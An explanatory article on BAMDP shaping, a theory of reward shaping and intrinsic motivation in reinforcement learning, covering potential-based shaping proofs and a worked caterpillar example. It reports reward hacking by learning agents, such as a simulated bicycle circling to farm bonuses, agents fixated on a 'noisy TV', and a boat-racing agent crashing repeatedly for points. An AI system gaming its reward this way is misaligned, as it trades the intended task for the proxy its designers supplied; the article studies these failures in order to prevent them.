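# BAMDP shaping: intrinsic motivation and reward shaping as pseudo-rewards in a Bayes-adaptive MDP

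## Why added rewards go wrong, and the potential-based remedy

BAMDP shaping is a theory of the extra rewards that designers give reinforcement learning agents to guide their learning. A reinforcement learning agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Extra rewards can speed this up, but they can also lead the agent to settle on behaviour that nobody wanted. The theory explains both outcomes and gives conditions under which an agent cannot gain by chasing the extra rewards at the expense of its real task. Aly Lidayan, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, set out the theory in *BAMDP Shaping*, which they released in September 2024 and presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in April 2025. The name refers to the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a model that treats what the agent has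 learned so far as part of its situation. The theory builds on an older one for ordinary Markov decision processes.

### Tasks, rewards and pseudo-rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a task. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s'|s, a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s') for that move, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Transitions and rewards depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule that picks an action from the current state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards,

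G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes three steps after the first counts as 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

Many tasks give rewards rarely. A robot may receive none until it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place, and an agent that starts by acting at random could take a very long time to do all three. Designers therefore add pseudo-rewards, which are rewards beyond the task's own. Reward shaping uses pseudo-rewards F(s, a, s') that depend on the current transition and usually encode knowledge of the task, such as a reward for getting closer to a goal. Intrinsic motivation uses general-purpose pseudo-rewards, such as bonuses for novelty or surprise, which may depend on the agent's whole history.

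The best-known failure of reward shaping involves a simulated bicycle. In their first experiments, described in 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In lecture slides that share the title of the 1999 paper they discuss, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a short row of positions leading to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and any other move gives −1. A bonus of 3 for moving towards the goal raises the reward for such a move from −1 to 2, while moving back still gives −1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it moves forward and back. Because the example has no discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more reward than one that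 reaches the goal.

Lidayan and colleagues call it reward hacking when an agent settles on behaviour that maximises task reward plus pseudo-reward at the expense of task reward. Intrinsic motivation can cause this too. A bonus for observations that are hard to predict should lead an agent to unexplored places, but the agent can get stuck watching a "noisy TV" that flips channels at random, because its images stay hard to predict. A bonus for observations that are easy to predict can leave an agent sitting in front of a blank wall.

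### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules out the bicycle's circles. The designer chooses a potential φ, a function that scores how desirable each state is, and pays the agent for the change in it:

F(s, a, s') = γφ(s') − φ(s)

Adding F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential. The proof uses a telescoping sum, whose middle terms cancel. One example is a three-step path through states with potentials 2, 4, 7 and 10, with γ = 0.9.

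| Step | Pseudo-reward | Discount | Contribution to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 | 1 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 10 − 7 = 2.0 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| Total | | | 5.29 |

The potential of 4 enters the total twice, as +0.9 × 4 when the agent arrives and as −0.9 × 4 when it leaves. The 7 cancels in the same way. What survives is 0.9³ × 10 − 2 = 5.29, and a path between the same endpoints through potentials of 1 and 0 would give 5.29 as well. For a path of N steps the total is

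γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀).

The first part, the discounted last potential, is the boundary term. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the boundary term goes to zero as N grows, and every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, −φ(s₀). Averaged over starting states, each policy's expected return falls by the mean initial potential, by a lemma in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). The ranking of policies therefore does not change. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies are also preserved, because a policy that falls slightly short of the best in the shaped task falls short by the same amount in the original.

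In the row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 to each forward move, but they now subtract 3 from each backward move. A round trip therefore has a total reward of −2, the same as before shaping. A loop can nonetheless collect positive pseudo-rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If a state has potential −10 and γ is 0.9, an agent that stays there receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step. Over an endless run, the discounted total is 10. Shaping adds the same amount to every other policy from that state, so staying put brings no advantage.

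The 1999 theorem has a converse. Suppose some F pays 5 in total along one route and 3 along another, although both routes join the same two states in the same number of steps. No potential could produce this, because the telescoped total depends only on the endpoints and the length. Now let the task itself pay 1 more on the second route. The second route is better in the original task, but with shaping the first wins by 5 to 4. For any F outside the potential-based form, Ng and his co-authors showed, there is some choice of transitions and task rewards that makes the agent's best shaped policy a bad one. Readers sometimes take this to mean that every other pseudo-reward does harm. The claim is weaker, as Bahrpeyma stresses: no other form is safe for all transition dynamics, and a designer who knows more about the task at hand may find others that are safe there. (Multiplying all rewards by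 a positive number is harmless too, trivially.)

### When the episode ends

Most training runs in episodes, where the agent acts until it reaches a goal or runs out of time, then starts again. Because each episode ends, the boundary term may not fade completely, and the agent's choices determine the term's size by determining where the agent finishes.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample. From a state with potential 0, the agent can step to one of two exits. The first gives no reward and has potential 1000; the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. With shaping, the first exit is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent should take the exit with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1), as practically every discount factor in use does.

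Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the pseudo-reward for the final move, but that only moves the problem one step back, to the potentials of the states next to the exits. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends fixes the problem. In the three-step path above, the last pseudo-reward then becomes 0.9 × 0 − 7 = −7. This cancels the earlier gains and brings the discounted total to 1.6 + 2.07 − 5.67 = −2, which is −φ(s₀) again. The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode, when any state may be the last. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

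### The potential as a first guess

The theorem concerns which policies are best and leaves open how fast an agent finds them. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what the pseudo-rewards do along the way. The result is for tabular Q-learning, where the agent keeps a table of Q-values, one estimate Q(s, a) of future return for each state and action, and corrects an entry after each move by a fraction of the error

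r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. Take two such learners with the same experience. One receives potential-based pseudo-rewards. The other receives none, but starts with φ(s) added to all its entries for each state s. In the second learner's error, the raised entries for s' contribute an extra γφ(s') and the raised entry for s subtracts φ(s), which together make up F. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at every step, and they stay φ(s) apart for good. Since that gap is equal for all actions in a state, the two learners also act alike, provided that they choose actions by differences between Q-values and ignore absolute size. The common selection rules all do.

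A potential is thus a first guess at the value of each state, and a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that in some goal-finding tasks, initial values that are too low can make search time exponential in the number of states and actions, whereas optimistic values keep it polynomial if actions have deterministic outcomes. The ideal potential is the true optimal value of each state. The best action in every state then has a shaped value of zero and all worse actions have negative values, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Nobody knows the optimal values in advance, but rough estimates help. In a grid world where moves went as intended only 80% of the time, Ng and his colleagues estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential. They found that potentials of this kind could cut learning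 time substantially.

If an agent stores its values in a small table, a designer might as well set the initial values directly instead of shaping the reward. Most modern agents use neural networks, which have no table entries to set, so a pseudo-reward is often the easier way to supply prior knowledge.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the guess while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is possible if each potential is the one in force when the agent arrived in the state:

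F = γφ(s', t') − φ(s, t)

Here t is the time of arrival in s and t' is the time of arrival in s'. Suppose the agent enters a state when the state's potential is 4, and the designer raises it to 6 before the next move. If the next pseudo-reward subtracts the old 4, the terms cancel as before. If it subtracts 6, then 0.9 × (4 − 6) = −1.8 remains in the sum, and the guarantee fails. The proof does not require the potential to converge, although some researchers had argued that an agent could not converge until its potential did. Devlin and Kudenko ran their demonstrations with random potentials that never converged. They also showed that Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold when the potential changes over time, because initial values cannot reflect later changes.

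*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) applies this result. It uses guidance from a model that handles both images and text to build a potential for how close the agent is to its goal, and the potential keeps improving throughout training.

However, the proof sums over an infinite run, and Lidayan and colleagues object that it leaves out the episodic setting, where the final potential must be zero or at least independent of what the agent did. Many agents also store transitions and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma points out that the potentials no longer cancel if the agent recomputes only the arrival potential of a stored transition and keeps the old departure potential.

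### Bonuses that depend on the past

Novelty and curiosity bonuses fit poorly into this theory because they depend on the agent's history, the full record of states, actions and rewards so far. For example, if the bonus is 1/n for the nth visit to a state, the same move from s to s' can add 1 the first time and 0.01 the hundredth, so no function F(s, a, s') can describe it. Curiosity bonuses depend on history through a prediction model trained on the agent's experience. Adding such a bonus to the task reward does not in general give a valid MDP reward, so the 1999 theorem, which compares the optimal policies of two MDPs, does not apply.

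Bahrpeyma argues that when a potential depends on the learner's internal quantities, the invariance holds only in a larger process whose states include those quantities, not in the original MDP. If so, potentials that vary with time do not close the gap, even though a potential that changes with the agent's experience also changes with time. Episodes raise a further difficulty, because setting the last potential to zero cancels everything the agent earned for gathering information, although what it learned in one episode is still useful in the next.

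Lidayan and colleagues respond by including the agent's whole history in the state. Any pseudo-reward, even one that depends on the past, then becomes ordinary reward shaping in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. A potential function can therefore depend on what the agent knows as well as on the environment's current state.

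## Treating learning as a decision process over what the agent knows

### Adding the history to the state

An ordinary MDP describes a task with fixed rules, but a learning agent starts without knowing them. A Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) describes the task together with the agent's uncertainty about it. Lidayan and colleagues trace the model to work by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959 and by James Martin in 1967. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) instead credits Michael Duff with introducing it in 2002.

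The construction starts from a prior p(M), a probability distribution over the MDPs that the agent might face. For a maze-solving agent, the prior could give a probability to each possible layout. To keep things simple, all the possible MDPs share the same states, actions and discount factor, and differ only in their rewards, transitions and starting states. As the agent acts, it accumulates a history h = s₀a₀r₁s₁a₁r₂s₂…, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

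p(M|h) ∝ p(h|M) p(M)

An MDP that made the observed history likely gains probability, and one that made it unlikely loses it. The BAMDP then has these parts:

- A state ⟨s, h⟩ consists of the physical state s and the history h.
- The actions and the discount factor are those of the underlying MDPs.
- The reward for an action is its expected reward under the posterior, E[R(s, a)] over p(M|h).
- The probability of each next physical state and reward is also an average over the posterior. The history grows by the action taken, the reward received and the state reached.

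Because the state contains the whole history, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, as an MDP requires. Uncertainty about the task becomes ordinary randomness in the transitions.

A learning algorithm is a policy in this larger process, because it picks an action from the physical state and the history. Q-learning may seem to use only its table of Q-values, but it computes that table from the history. An algorithm's expected return in the BAMDP is its average return over tasks drawn from the prior, counting everything it earns or loses while it is still learning:

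J = E over p(M) of [r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The algorithm with the highest J is Bayes-optimal. It needs no separate rule for exploration. As *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, it chooses actions both for their reward and for information the agent can use to earn more reward later.

### A caterpillar chooses whether to explore

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the model with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed next to a bush. Eating at the weed always gives a reward of 21, and moving between the plants gives a reward of −5. In 10% of worlds, eating at the bush always gives 150, and in the other 90% it gives nothing. The caterpillar knows these odds but not which world it is in.

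Before the agent has tasted the bush, its expected reward for eating there is 0.1 × 150 = 15. Its first bite leads to one of two BAMDP states, a history containing a reward of either 150 or 0. After that, the agent knows which world it is in, and no randomness remains.

With γ = 0.95, a reward received at every step for ever is worth 20 times its size, so eating at the weed for ever is worth 21 × 20 = 420. A caterpillar that checks the bush first can stay if it finds food and otherwise return to the weed. From its first bite at the bush, this plan is worth

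0.1 × 3000 + 0.9 × (0 − 5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420) ≈ 637.

Including the journey, checking is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600, which beats 420. Eating once at the weed before checking the bush is worth 21 + 0.95 × 600 = 591, which is less than 600, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar sets off at once.

A caterpillar told in advance which world it was in would do better still. It would go straight to the bush if the bush was full, for a return of 2845, and otherwise stay at the weed, for 420. Its average return would be about 662, which is 62 more than the 600 it gets when it has to learn which world it is in.

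### Planning as if beliefs were fixed

Finding the Bayes-optimal algorithm means planning through every history that might arise, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four actions and two possible outcomes for each, there are 8¹⁰ possible ten-step histories, or about a billion. Most practical algorithms avoid this computation. Lidayan and colleagues model them as certainty-equivalent algorithms, which plan as if their beliefs would never change. At each step, such an algorithm finds the MDP policy with the highest expected return under its current beliefs, takes that policy's action, updates its beliefs, and plans again.

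The caterpillar has four deterministic policies to choose from, since it can either eat or leave at each plant. Starting at the weed, they have these expected returns:

| At the weed | At the bush | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | Leave | 420 |
| Eat | Eat | 420 |
| Leave | Eat | −5 + 0.95 × 300 = 280 |
| Leave | Leave | −5 × 20 = −100 |

An MDP policy depends only on the physical state, so none of these policies can express "stay at the bush if it has food, otherwise go back". The certainty-equivalent caterpillar therefore eats at the weed forever and never learns whether the bush has food, even though its beliefs about the odds are correct.

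It would make the same mistake if it hatched on the bush. Returning to the weed immediately is worth −5 + 0.95 × 420 = 394. The algorithm estimates that taking one bite first is worth about 389, which is the expected reward of 15 plus the discounted value of leaving afterwards, 0.95 × 394. (The paper gives 369, which does not match its own formula.) The bite seems slightly worse than leaving, but its true value is 637, because a caterpillar that found food would stay.

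*Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) shows a similar failure in a problem with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agent can open a door or take a penalty to listen first. An agent that knew where the tiger was would open the other door without listening, so an algorithm that averages the best policies for the two cases never listens. This algorithm does worse than an agent that only listens.

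Real algorithms usually take some random actions, so a real learner might reach the bush by accident. The certainty-equivalent model leaves out such implementation details and describes only the algorithms' objective, which does not include gaining information.

The cost of such mistakes follows from a lemma that Sham Kakade and John Langford proved for ordinary MDPs in 2002 and that Lidayan and colleagues apply to BAMDPs. Let π* be the Bayes-optimal algorithm and π an algorithm that takes the action aₜ with the highest estimated value at each step. Let V*(⟨s, h⟩) be the expected return of acting Bayes-optimally from a BAMDP state, and Q*(⟨s, h⟩, a) the expected return of taking action a first and acting Bayes-optimally afterwards. Then

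J(π*) − J(π) = E over π's own path of [Σ γᵗ (V*(⟨sₜ, hₜ⟩) − Q*(⟨sₜ, hₜ⟩, aₜ))].

The left-hand side is the algorithm's regret. It equals the discounted sum of the value each choice gives up compared with the best action available at that moment. Each time the caterpillar eats at the weed instead of leaving, it gives up 600 − 591 = 9. Over an endless run, these discounted losses add up to 9 × 20 = 180, the difference between 600 and 420.

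Wrong estimates do no harm as long as the best action still ranks first. A pseudo-reward can therefore help without making the estimates accurate, if it changes the ranking in the right places. Suppose the certainty-equivalent caterpillar receives a one-off bonus of 150 for reaching the bush. Going to the bush and eating there now seems worth 430, so it goes. Once it has collected the bonus, it returns to the weed without tasting anything. If it instead receives the 150 for its first bite at the bush, the plan seems worth 280 + 0.95 × 150 = 422.5, which is still enough to make it go. At the bush, eating then seems worth 450 and leaving only 394, so the caterpillar takes the bite, learns which world it is in, and acts as the Bayes-optimal caterpillar would.

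### The value of information and the value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state into two parts. With h₀ standing for the empty record at the start, before the agent has learned anything, they are:

Value of opportunity = V*(⟨s, h₀⟩)

Value of information = V*(⟨s, h⟩) − V*(⟨s, h₀⟩)

The value of opportunity is the return a Bayes-optimal learner could expect from the current physical state if it knew only the prior. The value of information is how much the history changes that expected return. The two add up to V*(⟨s, h⟩) by definition. Watching a noisy TV adds to the history, but the value of information stays at zero if nothing on the screen helps the agent earn more reward.

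| Caterpillar's situation | Total value | Opportunity | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the weed, nothing learned | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| At the bush, nothing learned | 637 | 637 | 0 |
| At the bush, found food | 3000 | 637 | 2363 |
| At the bush, found none | 394 | 637 | −243 |

Bad news therefore has a negative value of information, even though it saves the caterpillar from wasting time at an empty bush. The average value over the two outcomes is 0.1 × 2363 − 0.9 × 243, or about +18. Lidayan and colleagues say that exploring an empty section of a maze has positive value, because the agent can then search a smaller area. That can be true if the maze is certain to contain a reward, but if it may contain none, an empty section can lower the expected return, as the empty bush does.

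The average of 18 is small because it is measured against a caterpillar that is already at the bush and about to take its first bite, and the 637 already includes what that caterpillar expects to gain from learning. Moving from the weed to the bush raises the value of opportunity from 600 to 637, even though the only reason to go is to learn something. The split differs from the usual one between exploring and exploiting because part of the reward for exploring counts as opportunity until the agent has made the observation.

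### What each pseudo-reward signals

An algorithm can misjudge either part. It may ignore what it could learn, or it may start with poor guesses about which physical states are good. Lidayan and colleagues classify pseudo-rewards by which of these errors they correct. An attractive signal draws the agent towards value that it underestimates, and a repulsive signal warns it away from states that it overestimates. These are some of their examples:

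| | No opportunity signal | Repulsive opportunity signal | Attractive opportunity signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attractive information signal** | Prediction error, visit counts, information gain | Empowerment | Completing a subtask for the first time |
| **No information signal** | | Surprise minimisation | Goal proximity, ball possession |

Goal proximity rewards an agent for getting closer to a goal. If the agent can see the goal from the start, approaching it reveals nothing new, but states near the goal have a higher value of opportunity. An untrained agent does not know this, and the pseudo-reward provides that information. The pseudo-reward is misleading when closeness is a poor guide to value, for instance when the straight path toward the goal leads to a dead end. Points in a game can mislead an agent in the same way. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to crash repeatedly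 because that scored more points than finishing the race.

Surprise minimisation penalises unpredictable states. This suits a driverless car, because erratic traffic is dangerous and learning from crashes is too harmful. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that is also penalised for the changing advertisements in Times Square, so it would take needless detours around a safe and popular destination. A better penalty would cover only surprises that can cause accidents, such as the movements of other vehicles.

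Prediction-error bonuses reward the surprises that surprise minimisation penalises. They work when the agent can learn from what it failed to predict and that knowledge is useful for the task. A noisy TV fails the first condition. One remedy, random network distillation, rewards errors in predicting features of the current observation, so the reward for a repeated image soon fades even if the agent cannot predict when the image will appear. But a TV with an endless supply of new channels would still keep the agent watching, because each image is new, even though none is useful.

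Information gain rewards reductions in the agent's uncertainty, so pure noise adds no reward once the agent knows it is noise. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) found that information gain led to more thorough exploration than a novelty bonus, both in a small tabular setting and with agents that learned a neural model of their world. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the bonus fades as the agent learns, and policy values converge to those in the original MDP. The proof does not limit how much the agent loses before they converge.

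Information gain also measures how much the agent learns, regardless of whether it is useful. The caterpillar's first bite reduces the entropy of its beliefs by 0.47 bits whether or not it finds food, but the value of information is 2363 in one case and −243 in the other. An environment full of irrelevant things to learn can therefore distract the agent. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal or visible score. Players who unlocked more of the game's achievements tended to visit more varied states and to have more empowerment, but there was no significant correlation between achievements and information gain. A likely reason is that most actions had no effect, but players could still gain information by trying many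 of them in every state. The result partly reflects the measure, which was based on how often a player had tried each action in each state.

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions have on what happens next. It is the mutual information between action a and next state s':

I(s'; a|s) = H(a|s) − H(a|s, s')

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term rewards trying varied actions, which Lidayan and colleagues interpret as an attractive information signal. The second penalises states where the outcome does not reveal which action the agent took, because its actions no longer have predictable effects. This explains an earlier finding that agents threatened by predators or flowing lava shut themselves into small corners, even though empowerment was expected to draw them to places with many options, such as the middle of a room. A caught agent has no influence, so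 the repulsive signal from the second term outweighs the attraction of open space.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that influence can also distract an agent. They describe a machine with an alarm that may ring once after an unknown delay or may never ring. At the start, an agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, or keep the display on and press buttons that produce digits and random colours by a rule it already knows. An agent that maximises empowerment always keeps the display on, because it can control the digits. Agents that maximise prediction error also skip the inspection, and so do agents that maximise a count-based novelty bonus over 64 steps or more. An agent that maximises information gain inspects the machine for every discount factor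 below 1. Viteri and colleagues compare policies by the evidence they collect, whether or not it would help with any task, so their result supports information gain as a measure of how much evidence a policy collects, but not of how valuable that evidence is.

The typology can also account for other researchers' findings. Mikael Henaff and colleagues reported in 2023 that novelty bonuses based on an agent's whole lifetime work better when episodes take place in similar environments, while bonuses that reset each episode work better when the environments differ. Lidayan and colleagues explain that the more alike two environments are, the less an agent gains from repeating in one what it has already experienced in the other.

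However, the table alone can't tell a designer which pseudo-reward to use. Whether to reward or penalize surprise depends on how often surprises in the domain are useful or dangerous. A designer could answer such questions with the exact values, but computing them is generally intractable, and anyone who could compute them could run the Bayes-optimal algorithm directly and would need no pseudo-rewards. The typology therefore helps designers diagnose failures and state assumptions about a domain, but it doesn't specify how large a bonus should be. It also doesn't cover the bicycle that rode in circles, because that failure came from the form of the pseudo-reward and not from a poor choice of what to signal.

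### Two meanings of optimality

A Bayes-optimal learner may never find the best policy for the MDP it is in. If γ is 0.5, eating at the weed forever is worth 42 and checking the bush first is worth only about 14, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar never leaves the weed. It stays even in the 10% of worlds where the bush has food and going there would be worth 145. Staying is still the right choice given what the caterpillar knows, because it can't tell which world it is in without checking, and checking lowers its average return. The same holds for every discount factor between about 0.17 and 0.81. Below that range, staying at the weed is best even when the bush has food, and above it the caterpillar checks.

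*Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) points out that a Bayes-optimal policy is best on average over MDPs drawn from the prior, but not necessarily best for the particular MDP the agent faces. The agent may ignore some actions in some states, so its estimates are not guaranteed to converge to the truth, as *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes. Laurent Orseau proved in 2013 that in general environments a Bayes-optimal agent need not approach the best possible performance even in the limit. He called this the "good enough effect", since the agent eventually decides that exploring further would lose more reward than it is expected to gain. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) attributes the problem to the agent's choice of experience, because a Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally when given data from another policy that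 explores enough.

"Preserving optimality" can therefore mean two things. In the BAMDP, it means that the best learning algorithm with pseudo-rewards is also the best without them, judged by average return over the prior, including any return lost while learning. In the underlying MDP, it means that the best policy with pseudo-rewards is also best for the actual task, however much return the agent would lose while finding it. With γ = 0.5 and food at the bush, a caterpillar that stays at the weed is optimal in the BAMDP but far from optimal in its MDP. Lidayan and colleagues prove a separate theorem for each meaning. The BAMDP theorem applies to meta-reinforcement learning, which searches for good learning algorithms across many tasks, and the MDP theorem applies to an ordinary agent that must settle on a policy for a single task.

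## Shaping a meta-learner: potentials defined on histories

In meta-reinforcement learning, an outer algorithm called the meta-learner searches for a good learning algorithm. It draws a task from the prior, runs the current learning algorithm on that task for a full lifetime, and adjusts the algorithm's parameters to raise its return. Over many tasks, the search should approach a Bayes-optimal algorithm. Designers can speed up the search with pseudo-rewards, such as a bonus for learning algorithms that try more varied actions. The meta-learner may then settle on an algorithm that collects the bonus but explores badly for the tasks it will face. Lidayan and colleagues prevent this by using potential-based shaping with potentials defined on histories.

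### Paying for changes in the history

A BAMDP potential-based shaping function (BAMPF) is a pseudo-reward of the form

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁),

where hₜ₋₁ is the history hₜ without its last step. The potential φ can score the agent's physical state, what it has learned, or both. Suppose φ counts the different states visited so far and γ is 0.99. An agent that has seen three states receives 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96 for entering a fourth, and 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03 for returning to one it knows. No potential on the current state alone could make this distinction.

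Lidayan and colleagues suggest converting an existing pseudo-reward by using the quantity it measures as the potential. For information gain, the potential is the agent's certainty, which is minus the entropy of its beliefs. With γ = 1 this gives exactly the usual information gain, but discounting changes the result. The caterpillar starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bush, so its potential is −0.47. With γ = 0.95, each step that leaves it equally uncertain gives a pseudo-reward of 0.95 × (−0.47) + 0.47 ≈ 0.023, and the first bite at the bush gives the full 0.47. A caterpillar that never leaves the weed receives a discounted total of 0.023 × 20 ≈ 0.47 over an endless run, and one that goes straight to the bush receives 0.023 + 0.95 × 0.47 ≈ 0.47. The potential therefore affects the timing of the pseudo-rewards but not their discounted total.

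Potentials on beliefs are older than the BAMPF. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) used them for planning in partially observable MDPs, where the agent cannot see the state directly and keeps a probability distribution over it. These potentials could average a score over the possible states or measure how certain the agent was.

*Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to BAMDPs. Its agent knows the reward function but not the transition probabilities, and it plans by searching a tree of possible future states and beliefs. To compute one of the paper's potentials, the agent samples several MDPs from its current beliefs, solves each, and averages their optimal values, weighted by each MDP's probability. The paper reported that shaping significantly improved learning on standard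 benchmarks.

Their work also shows that shaping can be harmless but useless. The search keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each state it might explore next. Shaping lowers the true values by the potential, so the natural approach is to subtract the potential from both bounds. Kim and colleagues proved that the search then expands exactly the same states as it would without shaping. They therefore subtracted the potential only from the lower bound, and subtracted a constant from the upper one. The potential can then affect which states the search expands, while the final choice of action from any given tree stays the same as with the original rewards.

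Lidayan and colleagues point out that this earlier work did not prove the shaping theorem for BAMDPs, where observed rewards become part of the state. This matters little in the setting of Kim and colleagues, because their agent already knows the reward function. It learns nothing new from rewards, and the BAMDP is an MDP whose states include beliefs. The theorem on histories also covers unknown rewards and learning algorithms that keep no explicit beliefs.

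### Why the best algorithm stays the best

Lidayan and colleagues prove that every optimal algorithm for the shaped BAMDP is guaranteed to be Bayes-optimal for the original one if and only if the pseudo-reward is a BAMPF.

The proof that a BAMPF is sufficient leaves the pseudo-rewards out of the history, so shaping does not change the BAMDP's states or transitions. The learning algorithm receives the task's own rewards, and only the meta-learner receives the pseudo-rewards. This loses no information about the task, because the pseudo-rewards are given by F, a known function of the history.

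As in an ordinary MDP, the middle terms cancel, and the discounted pseudo-rewards over the first N steps add up to γᴺφ(h_N) − φ(h₀). If the potential is bounded, the boundary term vanishes as N grows, and each algorithm's expected return becomes

J′ = J − E[φ(h₀)].

The initial history h₀ contains only the starting state, which the algorithm does not choose, so the ranking of algorithms stays the same.

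### Every bonus has to be paid back

The printed proof drops the boundary term without requiring a bounded potential. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem has no separate terminal condition, although his own account of potential-based shaping requires bounded potentials when a task never ends. When potentials are defined on histories, the result depends almost entirely on their being bounded.

In an ordinary MDP, an agent can reach the same state by many routes, and one potential has to fit all of them. That is why most pseudo-rewards have no potential. A history, however, has only one predecessor. Given any pseudo-reward F, one can set φ(h₀) = 0 and work forward:

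φ(hₜ) = (F(hₜ) + φ(hₜ₋₁)) / γ

This satisfies the definition of a BAMPF at every step, for any F. Taken literally, the definition therefore covers every pseudo-reward, and the theorem would imply that all of them are safe.

A bonus of 1 for each step spent watching a noisy TV shows what goes wrong. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always watches has potentials of 0, 1.11, 2.35, 3.72 and so on, growing without limit. Discounting does not shrink the boundary term to zero. After three steps it is 0.9³ × 3.72 = 2.71, which equals the discounted bonus so far (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), and in the long run it approaches 10. An agent that never watches has a potential of 0 throughout. The bonus therefore adds 10 to the first agent's long-run return and nothing to the second's, so it can change which of them is best.

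The effective restriction is therefore that the boundary term must vanish. The total discounted pseudo-reward is then −φ(h₀) whatever the agent does, and from any later history hₜ the remaining discounted pseudo-rewards sum to −φ(hₜ). When the potential is positive, the agent has received that much in advance and will lose it again regardless of its next actions.

The earlier bonus of 150 for the caterpillar's first bite at the bush can take this form. Let the potential be 0 before the bite and 157.9 afterwards. With γ = 0.95, the bite adds 0.95 × 157.9 ≈ 150 to the reward, and every later step subtracts 0.05 × 157.9 ≈ 7.9. Discounted to the time of the bite, these later penalties total 150, cancelling the bonus. A Bayes-optimal caterpillar would account for them and behave as before. The bonus can only influence a learner that does not yet predict the penalties correctly.

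### Whether other pseudo-rewards must fail

For the other direction of the theorem, Lidayan and colleagues try to build a task in which a pseudo-reward that is not a BAMPF makes the wrong algorithm optimal. They begin with a particular potential. For any history h, suppose the agent then repeats action a for ever, always receiving reward 0 and arriving in state s_a. They define φ(h) as minus the discounted pseudo-rewards along that path. If F does not fit this potential, then at some history h₁ an action a′, with reward r′ and next state s₂, breaks the formula by

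Δ = F(h₁a′r′s₂) − γφ(h₁a′r′s₂) + φ(h₁).

The constructed task has one real decision, with no uncertainty about the rules:

- Action a pays r′ + Δ/2 and leads to s_a, where the agent stays.
- Action a′ pays r′ and leads to s₂, from which the agent moves to s_a and stays.
- All later rewards are 0.

If Δ is positive, a is better by Δ/2 in the original task. But a′ collects Δ more in pseudo-rewards, so it is better by Δ/2 with shaping. For example, a one-off bonus of 1 for entering a room with a TV gives Δ = 1 if s₂ is that room. Going elsewhere then yields 0.5 more reward in the original task, but the bonus leads the agent to the TV room.

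The argument has a gap when the pseudo-reward depends on observed rewards. Action a gives a reward of r′ + Δ/2 in the constructed task, but the proof calculates the pseudo-rewards from a history that records a reward of 0. The simplest affected pseudo-reward is F(hₜ) = rₜ, which gives the agent its latest task reward a second time. Adding it doubles every return, so the best algorithm stays the best in every BAMDP. But the total pseudo-reward depends on what the agent does, so the boundary term of its potential does not vanish.

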